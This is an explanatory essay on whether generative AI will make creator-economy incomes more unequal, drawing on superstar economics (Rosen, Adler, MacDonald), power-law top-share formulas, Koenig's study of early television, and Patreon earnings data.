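# Will AI concentrate income further among people who sell their own identity?

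## What creators sell and how inequality among them is measured

A creator is a person who earns money from an audience that follows them personally. Creators include influencers on Instagram and TikTok, live streamers on Twitch, podcasters, YouTube presenters and people who sell subscriptions to their own posts. They work in an attention market, where sellers compete for people's limited time and earn from it through advertising, sponsorship, subscriptions or sales. A few stars earn fortunes, and a great many creators earn little. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound and video on request, has made it much cheaper to fill such a market with material. It is unclear whether this will give the stars a larger share of the money, and the answer depends a good deal on what exactly creators sell.

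### Identity and content

A viewer who wants to poach an egg can choose among thousands of videos. If one disappears, another will work about as well, and the viewer may never learn the cook's name. Economists call such goods close substitutes, and anyone who makes one has little power over its price. A viewer who has followed one cook for six years may not be satisfied with someone else's video of the same dish. She spends time or money on contact with a particular person, which includes the cook's opinions, an ongoing story, and some confidence that the recommendations are sincere. That confidence depends on authenticity, the audience's belief, correct or not, that what it sees comes from a real, particular person.

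Most creators sell a mixture of their own identity and work that someone else could do. A rough test of how much depends on identity is to imagine an equally skilled stranger taking over the channel and ask how much of the income would remain. A channel of rain sounds would lose nothing, while a podcast built on two friends talking would probably lose nearly everything.

The industry does not make this distinction. EMARKETER (2026), a market research firm, defines a creator as any "person or entity" that makes original digital content to build and monetise an audience, and reserves "influencer" for an individual who can sway what people buy. Totals for the "creator economy" therefore include both faceless channels and people whom audiences know by name.

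Audiences also seem to be drawn to the person more in some media than in others. EMARKETER's *FAQ on the creator economy* (2026) cites a survey by Cumulus Media, a radio and podcast company, and Signal Hill Insights, in which 56% of weekly podcast listeners named podcast hosts as the type of influencer that matters most to them, nearly triple the share who named social media influencers. The size of the gap means little, because podcast listeners are bound to favour podcast hosts and Cumulus has an interest in the result.

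### Ways of earning

EMARKETER forecasts that US creators will take in $20.6 billion from social media in 2026, with 59% from sponsored content, 24.4% from platform payouts and 8.2% from affiliate marketing. The other 8% or so includes subscriptions and goods.

Of the ways creators earn money, platform payouts depend least on who the creator is. They are mostly shares of advertising revenue, plus bonus funds like those TikTok and Snapchat run, and they rise with views. A video about cooking eggs earns money whether or not viewers remember the cook, though a loyal following reliably provides its first viewers. Affiliate marketing, which pays a creator a commission when someone buys through a link, depends moderately on the creator's identity. Some buyers trust the recommendation, while others find the link when searching for a product, such as a kettle.

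Sponsorship depends much more on who the creator is. A brand can buy reach directly from the platform, so when it pays a creator to talk about its product, it is paying extra for the creator's standing with the audience. Subscriptions also depend on who the creator is. The best-studied case is Patreon, a site where followers pay creators a monthly sum. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, describe it as a tool for selling additional content to loyal subscribers, with very little means of finding new ones. Subscribers have usually found the creator on YouTube or Instagram and already decided to subscribe.

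The goods creators sell vary in how much they depend on the creator. A shirt with a catchphrase on it has little value without the person who says the phrase, but a chocolate bar can become popular with people who don't follow its founder.

Licensing a likeness is the clearest case of selling one's identity, because the person's face, voice and manner are the whole product. In January 2026 Khaby Lame, a silent comedian with more than 160 million TikTok followers, agreed to sell the company that manages his brand to a Hong Kong firm, Rich Sparkle Holdings, for shares nominally worth $975 million. According to the European Commission's *Khaby Lame sells his image rights to create AI-powered digital twins* (2026), the agreement gave the buyer exclusive rights to his brand for 36 months and let it use his face, voice and behavioural patterns to build an AI double, a synthetic version of a real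 person that the person has made or licensed. Three months later, TheWrap's *TikTok's Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out* reported that the deal had stalled or fallen apart and that Rich Sparkle's shares had lost more than 90% of their value. There is not yet a reliable way to price a likeness.

The forecast measures dollars, and the results look different when creators are counted instead. In a survey of 1,000 US creators for The Influencer Marketing Factory's *2026 Creator Economy Report* (2026), 21.6% named advertising revenue as a top source of income, 13.3% named creator payouts and 12.7% named brand partnerships. Sponsorship could bring in the most money overall and still be a main source of income for few creators if brands pay a minority very well. The two results are consistent with this explanation, but they come from different methods and don't prove it.

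All of these figures are uncertain. Platforms do not disclose what creators earn. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, thinks tax authorities and statisticians have long underestimated side hustles, as Ma (2026) reports in *The creator economy may be bigger than we think*. EMARKETER's subscription category covers only content on social media, which it defines to include YouTube and Twitch but apparently not a site like Patreon.

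### The limit on attention

Each of these ways of earning depends on the time an audience spends. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) asked about 6,100 people in the United States what they had done the day before. Leisure averaged 5.2 hours a day in 2025, half of it spent watching television. Games and leisure computer use, a category that includes social media, took 37 minutes, up from 25 in 2015.

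Media companies use a much larger number. EMARKETER's *US Time Spent With Media H2 2026 Update* (Cramer-Flood, 2026) put the average US adult's media use at 13 hours and 26 minutes a day in 2026. The two figures are compatible because the Bureau records only a person's main activity, while EMARKETER counts overlapping use twice. An hour on the phone in front of the television counts as an hour of each, according to the method note to EMARKETER's *US Adults Will Spend 12:55 a Day With Media in 2026* (2025). Some of the media time also falls within working hours.

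Media time can therefore grow, but slowly. EMARKETER's forecast for 2026 rose by 31 minutes between December 2025 and the later update, and 16 minutes of the new total are time spent with generative AI. EMARKETER's *AI fuels more desktop use while TV keeps its sports advantage* (2026) describes those 16 minutes as new screen time that took nothing from other media. But it also advises advertisers to assume that viewers are using a second or third screen, so part of the added time is divided attention. Worldwide, daily media use rose 8% in five years, from 7.62 hours in 2020 to 8.24 hours in 2025, according to PQ Media figures published by HispanicAd. The number of videos can multiply many times over in that period but viewing hours can't, so an extra hour for one creator comes largely out of someone else's.

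### Three separate questions

People who worry that AI will make creators' incomes more unequal may have any of three outcomes in mind. The top creators could take a larger share of income. The middle tier, meaning creators who make a living or a useful part of one without being stars, could earn less. Money could also move from creators to platforms or to the owners of AI personas, which are synthetic characters with no real person behind them.

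Any of these can happen without the others. If the market doubles and stars take most of the growth, the top share rises even though the middle tier earns no less in dollars. If platforms keep a larger share of advertising revenue and every creator's income falls by the same proportion, inequality among creators does not change.

It is already hard to tell from the statistics how much of the money spent on creator advertising goes to anyone other than the creators. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, expects US advertisers to spend $43.9 billion on creators in 2026, according to The Influencer Marketing Factory. That figure includes paid amplification, where a brand pays to show a creator's post to more people, and advertising placed next to creators' content. EMARKETER excludes amplification from sponsorship income, which makes up 59% of its $20.6 billion total, or about $12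 billion. The definitions differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but a good part of the gap presumably goes to platforms, so growth in this advertising need not raise creators' income.

### Top shares and the power-law exponent

The simplest measure of concentration is the top share, the fraction of all income that goes to the highest-earning 1% or 10%. Researchers also fit a curve to the incomes and describe it with a single number, so that they can compare markets or reason about one with incomplete data.

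The curve is a power law. Above some minimum income, the density of people at income x is proportional to x^(−α). The exponent α describes roughly how fast high incomes become rare, and a lower α means more inequality. In an example from Strauss and colleagues with α = 2, if 10,000 creators earn at least $100 a month, about 1,000 earn at least $1,000, about 100 earn at least $10,000, and about one earns at least $1 million.

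Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (2005) derives the top share from α. Write a = α − 1. The fraction of people with incomes above x is then (x/m)^(−a), where m is the minimum income, and the fraction of all money in their hands is (x/m)^(−(a−1)). Eliminating x between the two gives the share of the top fraction p:

share = p^(1 − 1/a)

With α = 2.5, a is 1.5, the power is one third, and the top 1% receive 0.01^(1/3), or about 22% of income. With α = 2.2, a is 1.2, the power is one sixth, and they receive about 46%. Lowering α from 2.5 to 2.2 therefore more than doubles the share of the top 1%. Some authors use α for the quantity called a here, so their exponents are lower by one.

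The same model shows why the top share and the middle tier need separate treatment. If the minimum is $1,000 and α is 2.5, Newman's formulas give an average of $3,000 and a median of about $1,590. If α drops to 2.2 and the minimum stays the same, the average doubles to $6,000 and the median rises slightly, to about $1,780. If there is no new money and the average stays at $3,000, the minimum falls to $500 and the median to about $890, a loss of 44%. The top 1% hold 46% of income in both cases where α is 2.2. What happens to the middle therefore depends on whether the total grows. At present it does, and EMARKETER forecasts a 16.2% rise in creators' social media revenue for 2026, far more than any rise in viewing time.

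Another weakness of the top share is that it depends on who counts as a creator. Take the market with α = 2.5 and add nine hobbyists with no income for every person who earns something. The top 1% of this larger group is the top 10% of the earners, and by the formula, they receive 46% of all income. The measured top 1% share has risen exactly as much as if α had fallen to 2.2, although nobody's income has changed. Cheap AI tools that bring in many beginners could produce such a rise on their own.

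### Where the formula stops working

At α = 2, each tenfold income band has a tenth as many people as the band below, earning ten times as much, so every band holds the same total income. Because the bands continue without limit, the theoretical mean is infinite. Below 2, higher bands hold more than lower ones, and the formula gives impossible results, such as a 316% share for the top 1% at α = 1.8.

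Any finite list of creators has an average income, but Newman points out that when α is below 2, the average is no guide to what another sample would show, because it depends on whether the sample happens to include an extremely high earner. The largest expected income among N creators grows roughly as N^(1/(α−1)). With ten times as many creators, the top earner would make about 4.6 times as much at α = 2.5, but about 18 times as much at α = 1.8. Strauss and colleagues put α for Patreon earnings at about 2, right at the threshold.

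Samples also understate the top share when the exponent is above the edge. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated incomes with an exponent of 2.1 in the notation used here, where the true share of the top 1% is 65.8%. The average measured share was 40.5% in samples of 1,000 people and still only 60.7% in samples of 100 million. A survey of a thousand creators will usually miss the highest earners, and measured concentration will rise as a market gains members, even if the underlying distribution stays the same.

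Taleb and Douady recommend estimating the exponent first and calculating the share from it. This is better but can still be far off: by their calculation, an error of 0.3 in the exponent can move the share by 25 percentage points. The formula also describes only creators above the minimum where the power law begins to hold, because few real distributions follow a power law across their whole range.

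### What AI makes cheaper

Generative AI lowers the cost of making the first copy of a work by reducing the labour needed for scripts, editing, still images, video and translation. Creators have adopted these tools quickly. Adobe, which sells such tools, surveyed 16,000 creators in eight countries and found that 86% use generative AI in their creative work (cited in Woodbridge and O'Hare's *Dream Machine*, 2026). Woodbridge, who runs a studio in the north-west of England, argues that drawing, mixing, editing and rendering skills are becoming a utility, and that people will still pay for taste, intent and authenticity. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but it is a clear version of the argument that identity will keep its value.

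The time a creator needed to answer fans used to grow in proportion to the number of fans, which limited how personal a large following could be. When the streamer IShowSpeed ran a round-the-clock broadcast in 2025, he used an AI avatar chatbot to keep interacting with the audience. An AI double can also present in many languages and time zones without the person being present.

Copying and distribution barely appear in this list because they were already almost free. Years before generative AI, YouTube could show a video to ten million more viewers at almost no cost to its maker.

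## Why a few performers earn most of the money

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) gives the standard explanation for why incomes in entertainment are so lopsided. Performances can be copied cheaply, and audiences do not accept two passable performers in place of one excellent one. In Rosen's model, small differences in talent therefore become very large differences in income, which economists call the superstar effect. Later economists agreed about the pattern but disagreed about the cause. Some attributed it to luck, or to people's wish to follow whoever everyone else follows. The disagreement matters here because AI tools may narrow differences in skill, and a star's income depends on those differences in only some of these theories.

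### Rosen's model

Rosen starts with the audience. A listener's enjoyment is the number of performances n multiplied by their quality z. Each performance costs its price p plus a fixed cost s, mostly time, which is the same for a good show and a bad one. One unit of enjoyment therefore costs (p + s)/z. If shows of different quality are all to find buyers, this cost has to come out the same for each of them. Call it v, and the price of a show of quality z is

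p(z) = vz − s

Suppose v is $1 and s is $8. A show of quality 9 then sells for $1 and a show of quality 10 for $2, so an 11% improvement doubles the price. The listener gives up the same evening either way and would rather spend it on the better show. Economists call this imperfect substitution. *Superstars*, a handbook entry by Schulze, quotes Rosen's examples that several mediocre singers in a row do not amount to one outstanding performance, and that most people would pay over 10% more for a surgeon who saves 10% more lives.

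Next comes the performer, who has talent q and chooses an audience of size m. The quality that reaches the audience is z = h(q, m). It rises with talent and usually falls as the audience grows, because people at the back of a hall hear less. The performer picks the audience that gives the highest net revenue:

R(q) = the largest value of p(z)·m − C(m), where z = h(q, m)

C(m) is the cost of serving m people. Now raise talent slightly. Each of the m people receives a slightly better show and pays v for every extra unit of quality, so net revenue rises at the rate

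R′(q) = v · m · h_q

where h_q is the gain in received quality from a little more talent. The reward for extra talent is thus proportional to the size of the audience. More talented performers choose larger audiences, so the reward grows as talent rises and the curve R(q) bends upward.

An invented example shows how strong the bend can be. Three performers have talents of 9, 10 and 11, and every 1,000 people in the hall lower the quality by one unit. There are no other costs, v is $1 and s is $8. The most profitable audience is then 500 × (q − 8) people, and net revenue is $250 × (q − 8)². The performer with talent 11 is 10% better than the one with talent 10 and earns 125% more.

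Broadcasting changes h because one performance can serve many people at almost no extra cost per person, which is close to joint consumption. Suppose it now takes 10,000 people to reduce quality by one unit. Every performer can supply far more, so v must fall until audiences take up the extra supply. How far it falls depends on how much more they want as enjoyment gets cheaper, and the table shows two possibilities.

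| | Live hall, v = $1.00 | Broadcast, v = $0.85 | Broadcast, v = $0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at talent 9 | $250 | nothing | nothing |
| Income at talent 10 | $1,000 | $735 | nothing |
| Income at talent 11 | $2,250 | $5,360 | $2,000 |
| Star's share of the total | 64% | 88% | 100% |

The middle column shows the familiar superstar outcome. The star's income more than doubles, the runner-up loses about a quarter and the weakest performer leaves. In the right-hand column, audiences want little more than before, and the star takes the entire market but earns less than she did in the hall. A rising top share therefore does not guarantee rising incomes at the top. The right-hand outcome is a real possibility for creators because viewing hours grow slowly, although advertisers' spending has so far grown much faster.

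If a larger audience doesn't make the experience worse for anyone, as with a recording, nothing limits the audience and the best performer serves everyone. Competition from the runner-up, who can use the same technology, still limits her price. A small difference in quality can be worth a great deal when a mass audience pays for it, provided people can perceive the difference.

The result depends on the size of that difference, as Adler points out in *Stardom and Talent* (2005). A performer who is far better than the rest is a monopolist, and unless demand responds strongly to price, she earns the most by charging a high price and selling to only part of the audience. If several performers are equally good, one of them still serves the whole market because the cost of making a recording is spread over every copy, but competition holds her price down to average cost. She then earns no more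 than her poorest rival would in an ordinary job. To be both hugely popular and hugely rich, a star must be enough better than her rivals to charge more than average cost, but not so much better that she does best by selling to only part of the audience.

Rosen's model also leaves things out, in some cases deliberately. Schulze notes that it would predict two or three film stars of each sex, but there are many more because tastes differ and people like variety. The pure broadcasting case excludes work that takes the performer's own time for each customer, such as answering messages. Rosen treats talent as fixed and visible to everyone, so the model does not explain how performers are discovered or become stars.

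### Whether prices must rise ever faster

In the model above, p(z) is a straight line because every listener has the same fixed cost s. Rosen conjectured that if listeners differed, the line would curve upward, so each further step in quality would add more to the price than the last. He also conjectured that ordinary consumer behaviour would rule out the opposite shape, in which prices flatten towards the top.

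Connoisseurs don't always go to hear the greatest singers. A newcomer to opera has to put in more effort to get anything out of an evening, so the ticket price is a smaller part of what she gives up. A steep rise in ticket prices therefore deters her less than it would a connoisseur. If prices rise more and more steeply with quality, newcomers choose the superstars and connoisseurs look for bargains among lesser-known singers. But a market can also settle the other way, with connoisseurs going to the greatest singers and prices levelling off near the top. Which pattern appears depends on how many listeners and performers there are of each kind.

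Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, finds that superstar effects can appear in markets without the features Rosen relied on, and that Rosen's main result, that small gaps in quality produce large gaps in earnings, may not hold.

The error about prices has less effect on Rosen's account of audiences. A star's income is price times audience, so a star with ten million buyers can earn a great deal even at a flat price. Much of what creators offer is free, so differences in advertising income come from the size of the audience and what advertisers will pay to reach it. The shape of the price line matters more for subscriptions and concert tickets.

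### Popularity without greater talent

Adler believes that many performers are talented enough to be stars and that most of them never become one. He published this theory in 1985, and the 2005 handbook chapter restates it. It rests on George Stigler and Gary Becker's idea that people build up "consumption capital" in an art, so the more they know about it, the more they enjoy it. Listeners gain this knowledge from the work itself, from talking about it with friends, and from reading about it in the press. The last two are easier when the performer is popular. Someone who follows an obscure singer may enjoy the songs just as much at first but will have nobody to discuss them with. So people prefer to follow popular performers.

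Stars then emerge by chance. When people choose another performer to follow, they pick at random among equals, and one performer happens to end up slightly ahead. That makes her slightly more attractive to the next person, others switch to her, and her lead keeps growing. Performers can try to start this process themselves. Adler mentions authors who buy copies of their own books to reach the bestseller list and musicians who pay disc jockeys to play their records. This publicity need not reflect talent, and the eventual star may be less talented than the performers she beats.

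Audiences still come to believe that the star is better. A fair comparison would require them to know both performers equally well, but fans who have heard one singer hundreds of times give an unfamiliar one only a quick listen. They find the newcomer flat and conclude that she deserved to fail. Adler calls the result a hierarchy of "pseudo-talent", which success creates and which then appears to justify the success.

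This fits the sale of identity rather well. A follower who switches from one cook to an equally good rival can no longer use what she learned about the first cook's family and old jokes, and her friends may not know the rival.

In Rosen's market, an equally talented newcomer can take the star's customers by charging slightly less, but in Adler's, a small discount does not make up for losing the company of other fans. Adler's star can therefore keep her price high without being more talented than her rivals.

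Adler extends the argument to celebrities used as symbols, drawing on the legal scholar Michael Madow, who held that the public plays a large part in creating them. Madow's example is Albert Einstein. According to the research Madow relied on, Bohr and Schrödinger made contributions of similar weight. But when Einstein arrived in New York with a Zionist delegation in 1921, thousands of Jewish New Yorkers came to the port. Newspapers attributed the crowd to enthusiasm for Einstein and relativity, interviews followed, and he became the symbol of genius. A rival cannot quickly become a symbol by charging a lower fee, because becoming one requires the public's participation. Adler concludes that the price of using a famous name or face is probably too high. The same barrier would protect a creator who licenses her likeness today.

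### Reputation and reliability

Glenn MacDonald's model lies between the other two because performers differ in talent, as in Rosen's, but audiences cannot see that talent and have to infer it from past performances. In *The Economics of Rising Stars*, as Adler summarises it, every show is either good or bad, and all good shows are equally good. Performers differ only in how often they give a good one.

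Suppose half of all newcomers give a good show 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A newcomer's first show then has a 60% chance of being good. Three in four of those whose first show is good belong to the more reliable half, so their next show has a 75% chance of being good. After a bad first show, the chance is about 38%. Performers with bad reviews leave for other work, while those with good reviews draw larger crowds and charge more because their shows are more likely to be good.

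In MacDonald's 1988 paper, only the young enter the occupation and only the successful stay. The young are numerous and earn well below what they could make elsewhere. The few who succeed earn very well. Newcomers accept low pay for a chance at stardom, and that chance attracts more hopefuls than such occupations can support.

In this model, as in Rosen's, stars are paid for their talent, and two equally talented performers do equally well apart from chance in their early reviews. But a name is also valuable in its own right, because a record of good shows is useful only if the audience can attach it to somebody. Viewers can judge a familiar creator's next video by her earlier ones, but they have no such record for an anonymous clip.

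### Two artists and free copying

Rosen's theory suggests that cheap copying makes the best performer rich. An example in Borghans and Groot's *Superstardom and Monopolistic Power* (1998) casts doubt on this. In Adler's retelling, two consumers would each pay up to $1 for artist A's work and up to $2 for artist B's, and the work costs nothing to produce. Without copying, each artist can serve only one person, so A charges $1, B charges $2, and both consumers are equally satisfied.

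Now suppose both artists can copy their work for free. If B charged both consumers $1.50, each would be 50 cents better off. But A could charge 25 cents, leave each of them 75 cents better off, and take the whole market. To prevent this, B has to charge no more than $1. At that price she sells to both consumers and still earns $2, but her share of the money rises from two thirds to all of it because A now earns nothing.

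The result holds with larger numbers if the artists are evenly spaced. Take 1,000 consumers and 1,000 artists, whose work is worth 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to $10. Without copying, the best artist sells to one person for $10. With copying, she can sell to all 1,000, but the runner-up's work is worth only a cent less, so she can charge just one cent and again earns $10. She becomes rich only if her work is worth substantially more than the runner-up's. If the runner-up's work were worth $9, she would earn $1,000. With free copying, her income is the gap between first and second place multiplied by the size of the audience, and that gap may be tiny when there are many competent rivals.

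Borghans and Groot concluded that something besides talent and copying must keep audiences loyal. They proposed that people like to watch someone who is known to be the best, even when a less talented rival charges enough less to make up for the difference. Adler replies that this is contradictory, because if the lower price fully makes up for the lower talent, people have no reason to prefer the best. The contradiction disappears if people instead prefer the most popular performer, because a price cut that makes up for less talent does not make up for having fewer fellow fans. He argues that this change turns Borghans and Groot's theory into his own.

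They had rejected that theory for another reason. If several equally talented people could become the star, each would spend money promoting herself, and the spending would use up the prize. Adler answers that nobody would spend more than her chance of winning is worth. With a prize of $1 million and 100 equal contenders, each would spend at most $10,000, and the winner would keep at least $990,000. Together, the losers may spend almost as much as the prize, but their spending does not reduce what the star keeps.

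The example also raises the question of whether stars deserve what they earn. Borghans and Groot's Dutch article *Supersterren en superinkomens* argues that superstars take a much larger share of society's income than they contribute, and that restoring the balance would require changes in property rights. Michele Boldrin and David Levine disagree that superstars need market power. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, their theory is that superstars emerge even under perfect competition wherever the product is information that people can reproduce cheaply on a massive scale.

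The two-artist argument fits creators badly because it depends on the weaker artist's ability to cut her price, and a YouTube video is already free. A weaker creator can run fewer advertisements, but she cannot cut her price much below zero, so viewers choose the video they like better, even if the difference is slight. The star then collects advertising revenue on the whole audience. Borghans and Groot's example applies more directly to subscriptions and other paid content.

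### Tests on singers, pianists and footballers

Talent is hard to measure, so few studies have compared these theories directly. William Hamlen tried to do so with 115 singers who recorded in the United States between 1955 and 1987, using the harmonic richness of their voices to measure talent. Singers with better voices sold more records, but sales rose much less than proportionally with voice quality. Rosen's theory predicts that they rise more than proportionally. Schulze objects that voice quality is a poor measure of talent in popular music, where charm, lyrics and stage presence also matter. Bob Dylan, for example, did not succeed because of a harmonious voice.

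Kee Chung and Raymond Cox looked instead at the distribution of gold records from 1958 to 1989. In their model, customers buy records one after another. Each customer has a small constant chance of picking a record nobody has bought. Otherwise, the chance that she picks a given record is proportional to the number of people who have already picked it. Network scientists call this kind of process preferential attachment. It predicts that, among performers with any gold records, the share with exactly i is 1/(i(i + 1)), so half should have only one, a sixth should have two, and one in a hundred should have a hundred or more. The data fitted this well. For large i the formula is a power law with α = 2, about the exponent that Strauss and colleagues found on Patreon.

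Chung and Cox took the fit as evidence that luck is enough to make stars. It does show that the pattern can arise without differences in talent, but many other processes produce similar distributions. Schulze points out that people who want the best quality, but have some taste for variety and somewhat different tastes, could produce the same one.

Football gives a clearer measure of performance. Claudio Lucifora and Rob Simmons studied Italian players and found that pay was more skewed than talent. Adler suggests this may confirm his view that crowds prefer familiar players. But Rosen's model predicts the same skew, so the finding doesn't show which explanation is right.

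The best evidence that luck matters comes from the Queen Elisabeth Competition, a piano contest in Brussels whose organisers assign the order of performance at random. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that the order affected the results and that pianists who did well had more successful careers afterwards, so part of that later success came from chance. Adler thinks a high placing helps listeners who want to hear whoever others are hearing settle on the same pianist. Under MacDonald's theory, audiences instead took the result as a sign of ability, without allowing for the effect of the running order.

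### What television did to local entertainers

These studies all compare performers with one another. Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, instead tested Rosen's theory using a change in technology, the arrival of television in the United States. This test does not require measuring talent, because the theory predicts how a wider reach should change the distribution of pay.

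In Koenig's version of the model, theatres of different sizes hire performers of different talent, and the best performer works in the biggest theatre. Pay then follows a power law. Its exponent, a = α − 1, equals φ/(S + T), where S is the spread of theatre sizes, T is the spread of talent, and φ measures how much it costs to produce on a large scale. When a technology makes large-scale production cheaper, φ and a fall and inequality rises. If a starts at 1.5, a 20% fall in φ lowers it to 1.2, which more than doubles the top 1%'s share of total pay. The model also predicts fewer jobs in the middle, provided demand for entertainment does not grow too much.

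Television was a good test because early stations had to film live and close to their antennas, so a new station gave local actors, musicians, dancers and athletes a bigger audience while performers elsewhere carried on as before. Live audiences had usually been a few hundred people, and television audiences were about ten times that or more, according to Koenig's last working paper before publication. An earlier draft by Koenig put the increase for top entertainers at nearly threefold, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

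Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 to compare changes in 722 local labour markets with and without television stations. The federal government allocated stations by rules based on fixed local characteristics such as population. In 1948 the regulator found a mistake in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Towns that had been next in line missed out for a reason that had nothing to do with them, which gave Koenig a natural comparison group.

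A local television station raised the share of entertainers who were among the best-paid 1% of all Americans by 4.14 percentage points, an increase of 92%, according to Koenig's published appendix. Among entertainers, the share of income going to the top 10% rose by about 26%, to the top 1% by 57%, and to the top 0.1% by about 97%. Pay at the 99th percentile rose by about 20%, with a margin of error from 5% to 35%. The income shares are less certain than the count of people in the national top 1%, because the census did not record the highest wages exactly and Koenig had to estimate the shares from fitted power laws.

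Performers below the stars did much worse. Entertainment jobs fell by roughly 13%, and middle-income jobs suffered most, according to the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023). In the last working paper, the losses ran from the 25th to the 90th percentile of the national wage distribution, while the number of low-paid entertainers increased. The middle tier shrank as people stayed at home to watch television.

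Several checks support the claim that television caused this. Top entertainers' pay did not change in towns where the licence freeze had blocked a station, and neither did top pay for doctors, engineers and managers in towns that got one. The effect also disappeared after videotape arrived in 1956, when producers could film in one place and broadcast nationally, and local stations stopped creating local stars. Koenig gives the example of Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian and had a popular show on a Los Angeles station. He never became a national star, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings.

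Top pay also depended on competition between employers. It rose sharply in towns where two or more stations competed for the same performers, and hardly at all in towns with a single station. A larger audience increased revenue in both cases, but performers captured the increase only when they could threaten to leave. Creators who depend on one platform may be closer to the position of performers in single-station towns.

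Koenig's study is strong evidence that wider reach concentrates income, but weaker evidence that talent is the reason. Adler's theory predicts much the same thing, since a show that the whole city watches gives people more to talk about. Koenig traced 59 early television stars to the 1940 census and found that they were already unusually well paid. This fits Rosen's assumption that television rewarded existing talent more highly, but it would also fit if the performers were already popular and brought that popularity to television.

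Television is also an imperfect guide to AI because it increased performers' reach but left each station with limited hours to fill, whereas generative AI mainly reduces the cost of making things for platforms where anyone can upload. Koenig told the American Economic Association that he expects superstar effects only where audiences cannot replace one very good performer with two mediocre ones.

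### If differences in talent shrink

If AI tools help weak performers more than strong ones, the star earns less in Rosen's model. In the live-hall example, if the talents of 9 and 10 rise to 10.5 and 10.75 while the best performer stays at 11, her share of income falls from 64% to about 39% even before prices adjust. Prices would then fall because the others are supplying more quality, so her income would fall in dollars too.

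Koenig's formula gives a similar answer. If φ is 1.2 and S and T are both 0.4, a is 1.5. Halving T, the spread of talent, raises a to 2 and cuts the top 1%'s share of performers' pay from about 22% to 10%. The same model also gives performers' total share of the revenue, T/(S + T), which falls from a half to a third, with the rest going to the theatre owners. Pay becomes more equal among performers, but they earn less as a group because a theatre can more easily replace any one of them. If platforms take the place of theatres, the same narrowing of talent moves money from creators to platforms.

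MacDonald's stars would also lose some of their advantage, because a reputation for reliability is worth little when nearly everyone is reliable. If the reliable newcomers still succeed 90% of the time but the others now succeed 80%, a good first show raises the expected chance of a second good one by less than half a percentage point.

Adler's star need not lose anything, because she had no advantage in talent to begin with, and her followers still know her and have each other's company. The two-artist example can combine both theories. The most B can charge is the talent gap plus whatever her popularity is worth to a viewer. If the gap is $1 and popularity is worth 50 cents, she can charge $1.50. If the gap closes completely, she can still charge everyone 50 cents, while an equally good rival with no following earns nothing.

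Rosen's argument has two complications. First, on free, advertising-funded platforms, a star can keep her audience with a very small lead in talent, as long as viewers can notice it, so her income might hold up until the gap has almost closed. Second, talent in Rosen's model is whatever audiences value, including charm and timing. Software that gives everybody competent editing narrows one part of the gap but may not affect the rest. Viewers would then choose mainly on the remaining differences, and a creator with an unusual personality could keep much of her lead.

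Rosen's and Adler's theories differ most clearly when a newcomer is as good as an established creator and charges less for a subscription. In Rosen's model, she takes the established creator's subscribers, but in Adler's they stay with the creator their friends follow, and she has to wait for a lucky start of her own.

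## How creator earnings are spread today

Platforms keep creators' earnings private, so researchers work from Patreon subscriptions, leaked Twitch payment records, fees that brands pay through one company's software, South Korean tax returns and surveys. All show earnings concentrated at the top, but the top 1%'s share ranges from about 15% to about 60%. Much of that range comes from differences in which creators and which income each source covers.

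### Money from fans

Strauss and colleagues published their Patreon results in the journal *Industrial and Corporate Change* in July 2026, using monthly earnings data they bought from the company for March 2018, March 2021 and March 2024. They kept creators who earned more than $10 a month and linked to at most one social media platform, so they could compare, for example, creators whose fans come from YouTube with those whose fans come from Instagram. For each platform they estimated the power-law exponent α, where a lower number means more inequality.

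| Where the creator's fans come from | α in 2024 | Median earnings per month, all years | Average earnings per month, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1.80 | $47 | $250 |
| Instagram | 1.84 | $59 | $226 |
| Twitch | 1.93 | $46 | $198 |
| Facebook | 1.94 | $47 | $149 |
| Patreon only | 2.24 | $57 | $278 |
| Twitter/X | 2.35 | $72 | $373 |

Four of the six exponents are below 2, where the top-share formula does not work. They can be used to rank the platforms, but not to calculate the top 1%'s share.

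Median earnings tend to be lower where earnings are more concentrated (lower α), and Strauss and colleagues conclude that concentration goes with a weaker creator "middle class". The pattern rests on only six groups and has exceptions. For example, Instagram has a lower α than the Patreon-only group but a slightly higher median. The medians are also roughly $50 a month, or $600 a year, which is too little to live on, so the finding is more about people with small side incomes than about the middle tier.

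Twitter/X does best on both measures but is a poor benchmark. In 2024, 58% of its creators in the sample made adult content, whose buyers may pay more readily. Its power-law exponent also describes only about the top 5% of its creators, while YouTube's describes nearly half of YouTube creators.

α has generally fallen on YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook. Instagram changed the most, from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024, but this is also one of the least certain estimates. Two other statistical methods give a different result for Instagram in 2024, because it has fewer very high earners than the fitted line predicts. New creators also make the trend harder to interpret. The number of YouTube-linked creators in the data rose from 2,143 in 2018 to 14,457 in 2024, while their median earnings rose from $44 to $53 and then fell to $43. An influx of beginners could cause that fall even if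 no one earned less than before.

About a third of Patreon creators hide their earnings, and large earners do so most often. Strauss and colleagues estimated the missing earnings with a regression that uses the numbers of paid and unpaid members, the type of content and the year. It explains 78% of the variation in earnings among creators who disclose them, but its predictions are off by $81 on average, which is more than the median creator earns. The paper reports a sample of 104,719 creators, but the groups in its summary table add up to 201,079, possibly because the table counts some creators in more than one year.

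Patreon is only one source of income, and large creators may turn viewers into subscribers at a higher rate than small ones. Suppose attention follows a power law with α = 2.2, and earnings per viewer rise with the 0.2 power of audience size. Earnings then follow a power law with α = 2.0, which makes them more unequal than attention. A change in how readily fans pay could therefore lower α for earnings even if viewing stayed the same.

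*Life in Patreonia* (Hecker, 2023), an independent analysis, found a similar pattern, with median earnings of $25 a month and a Gini coefficient of 0.84. A Gini coefficient of 0 means everyone earns the same, and 1 means one person earns everything. No country has incomes that unequal. A pure power law with the same Gini coefficient would have an α of about 2.1.

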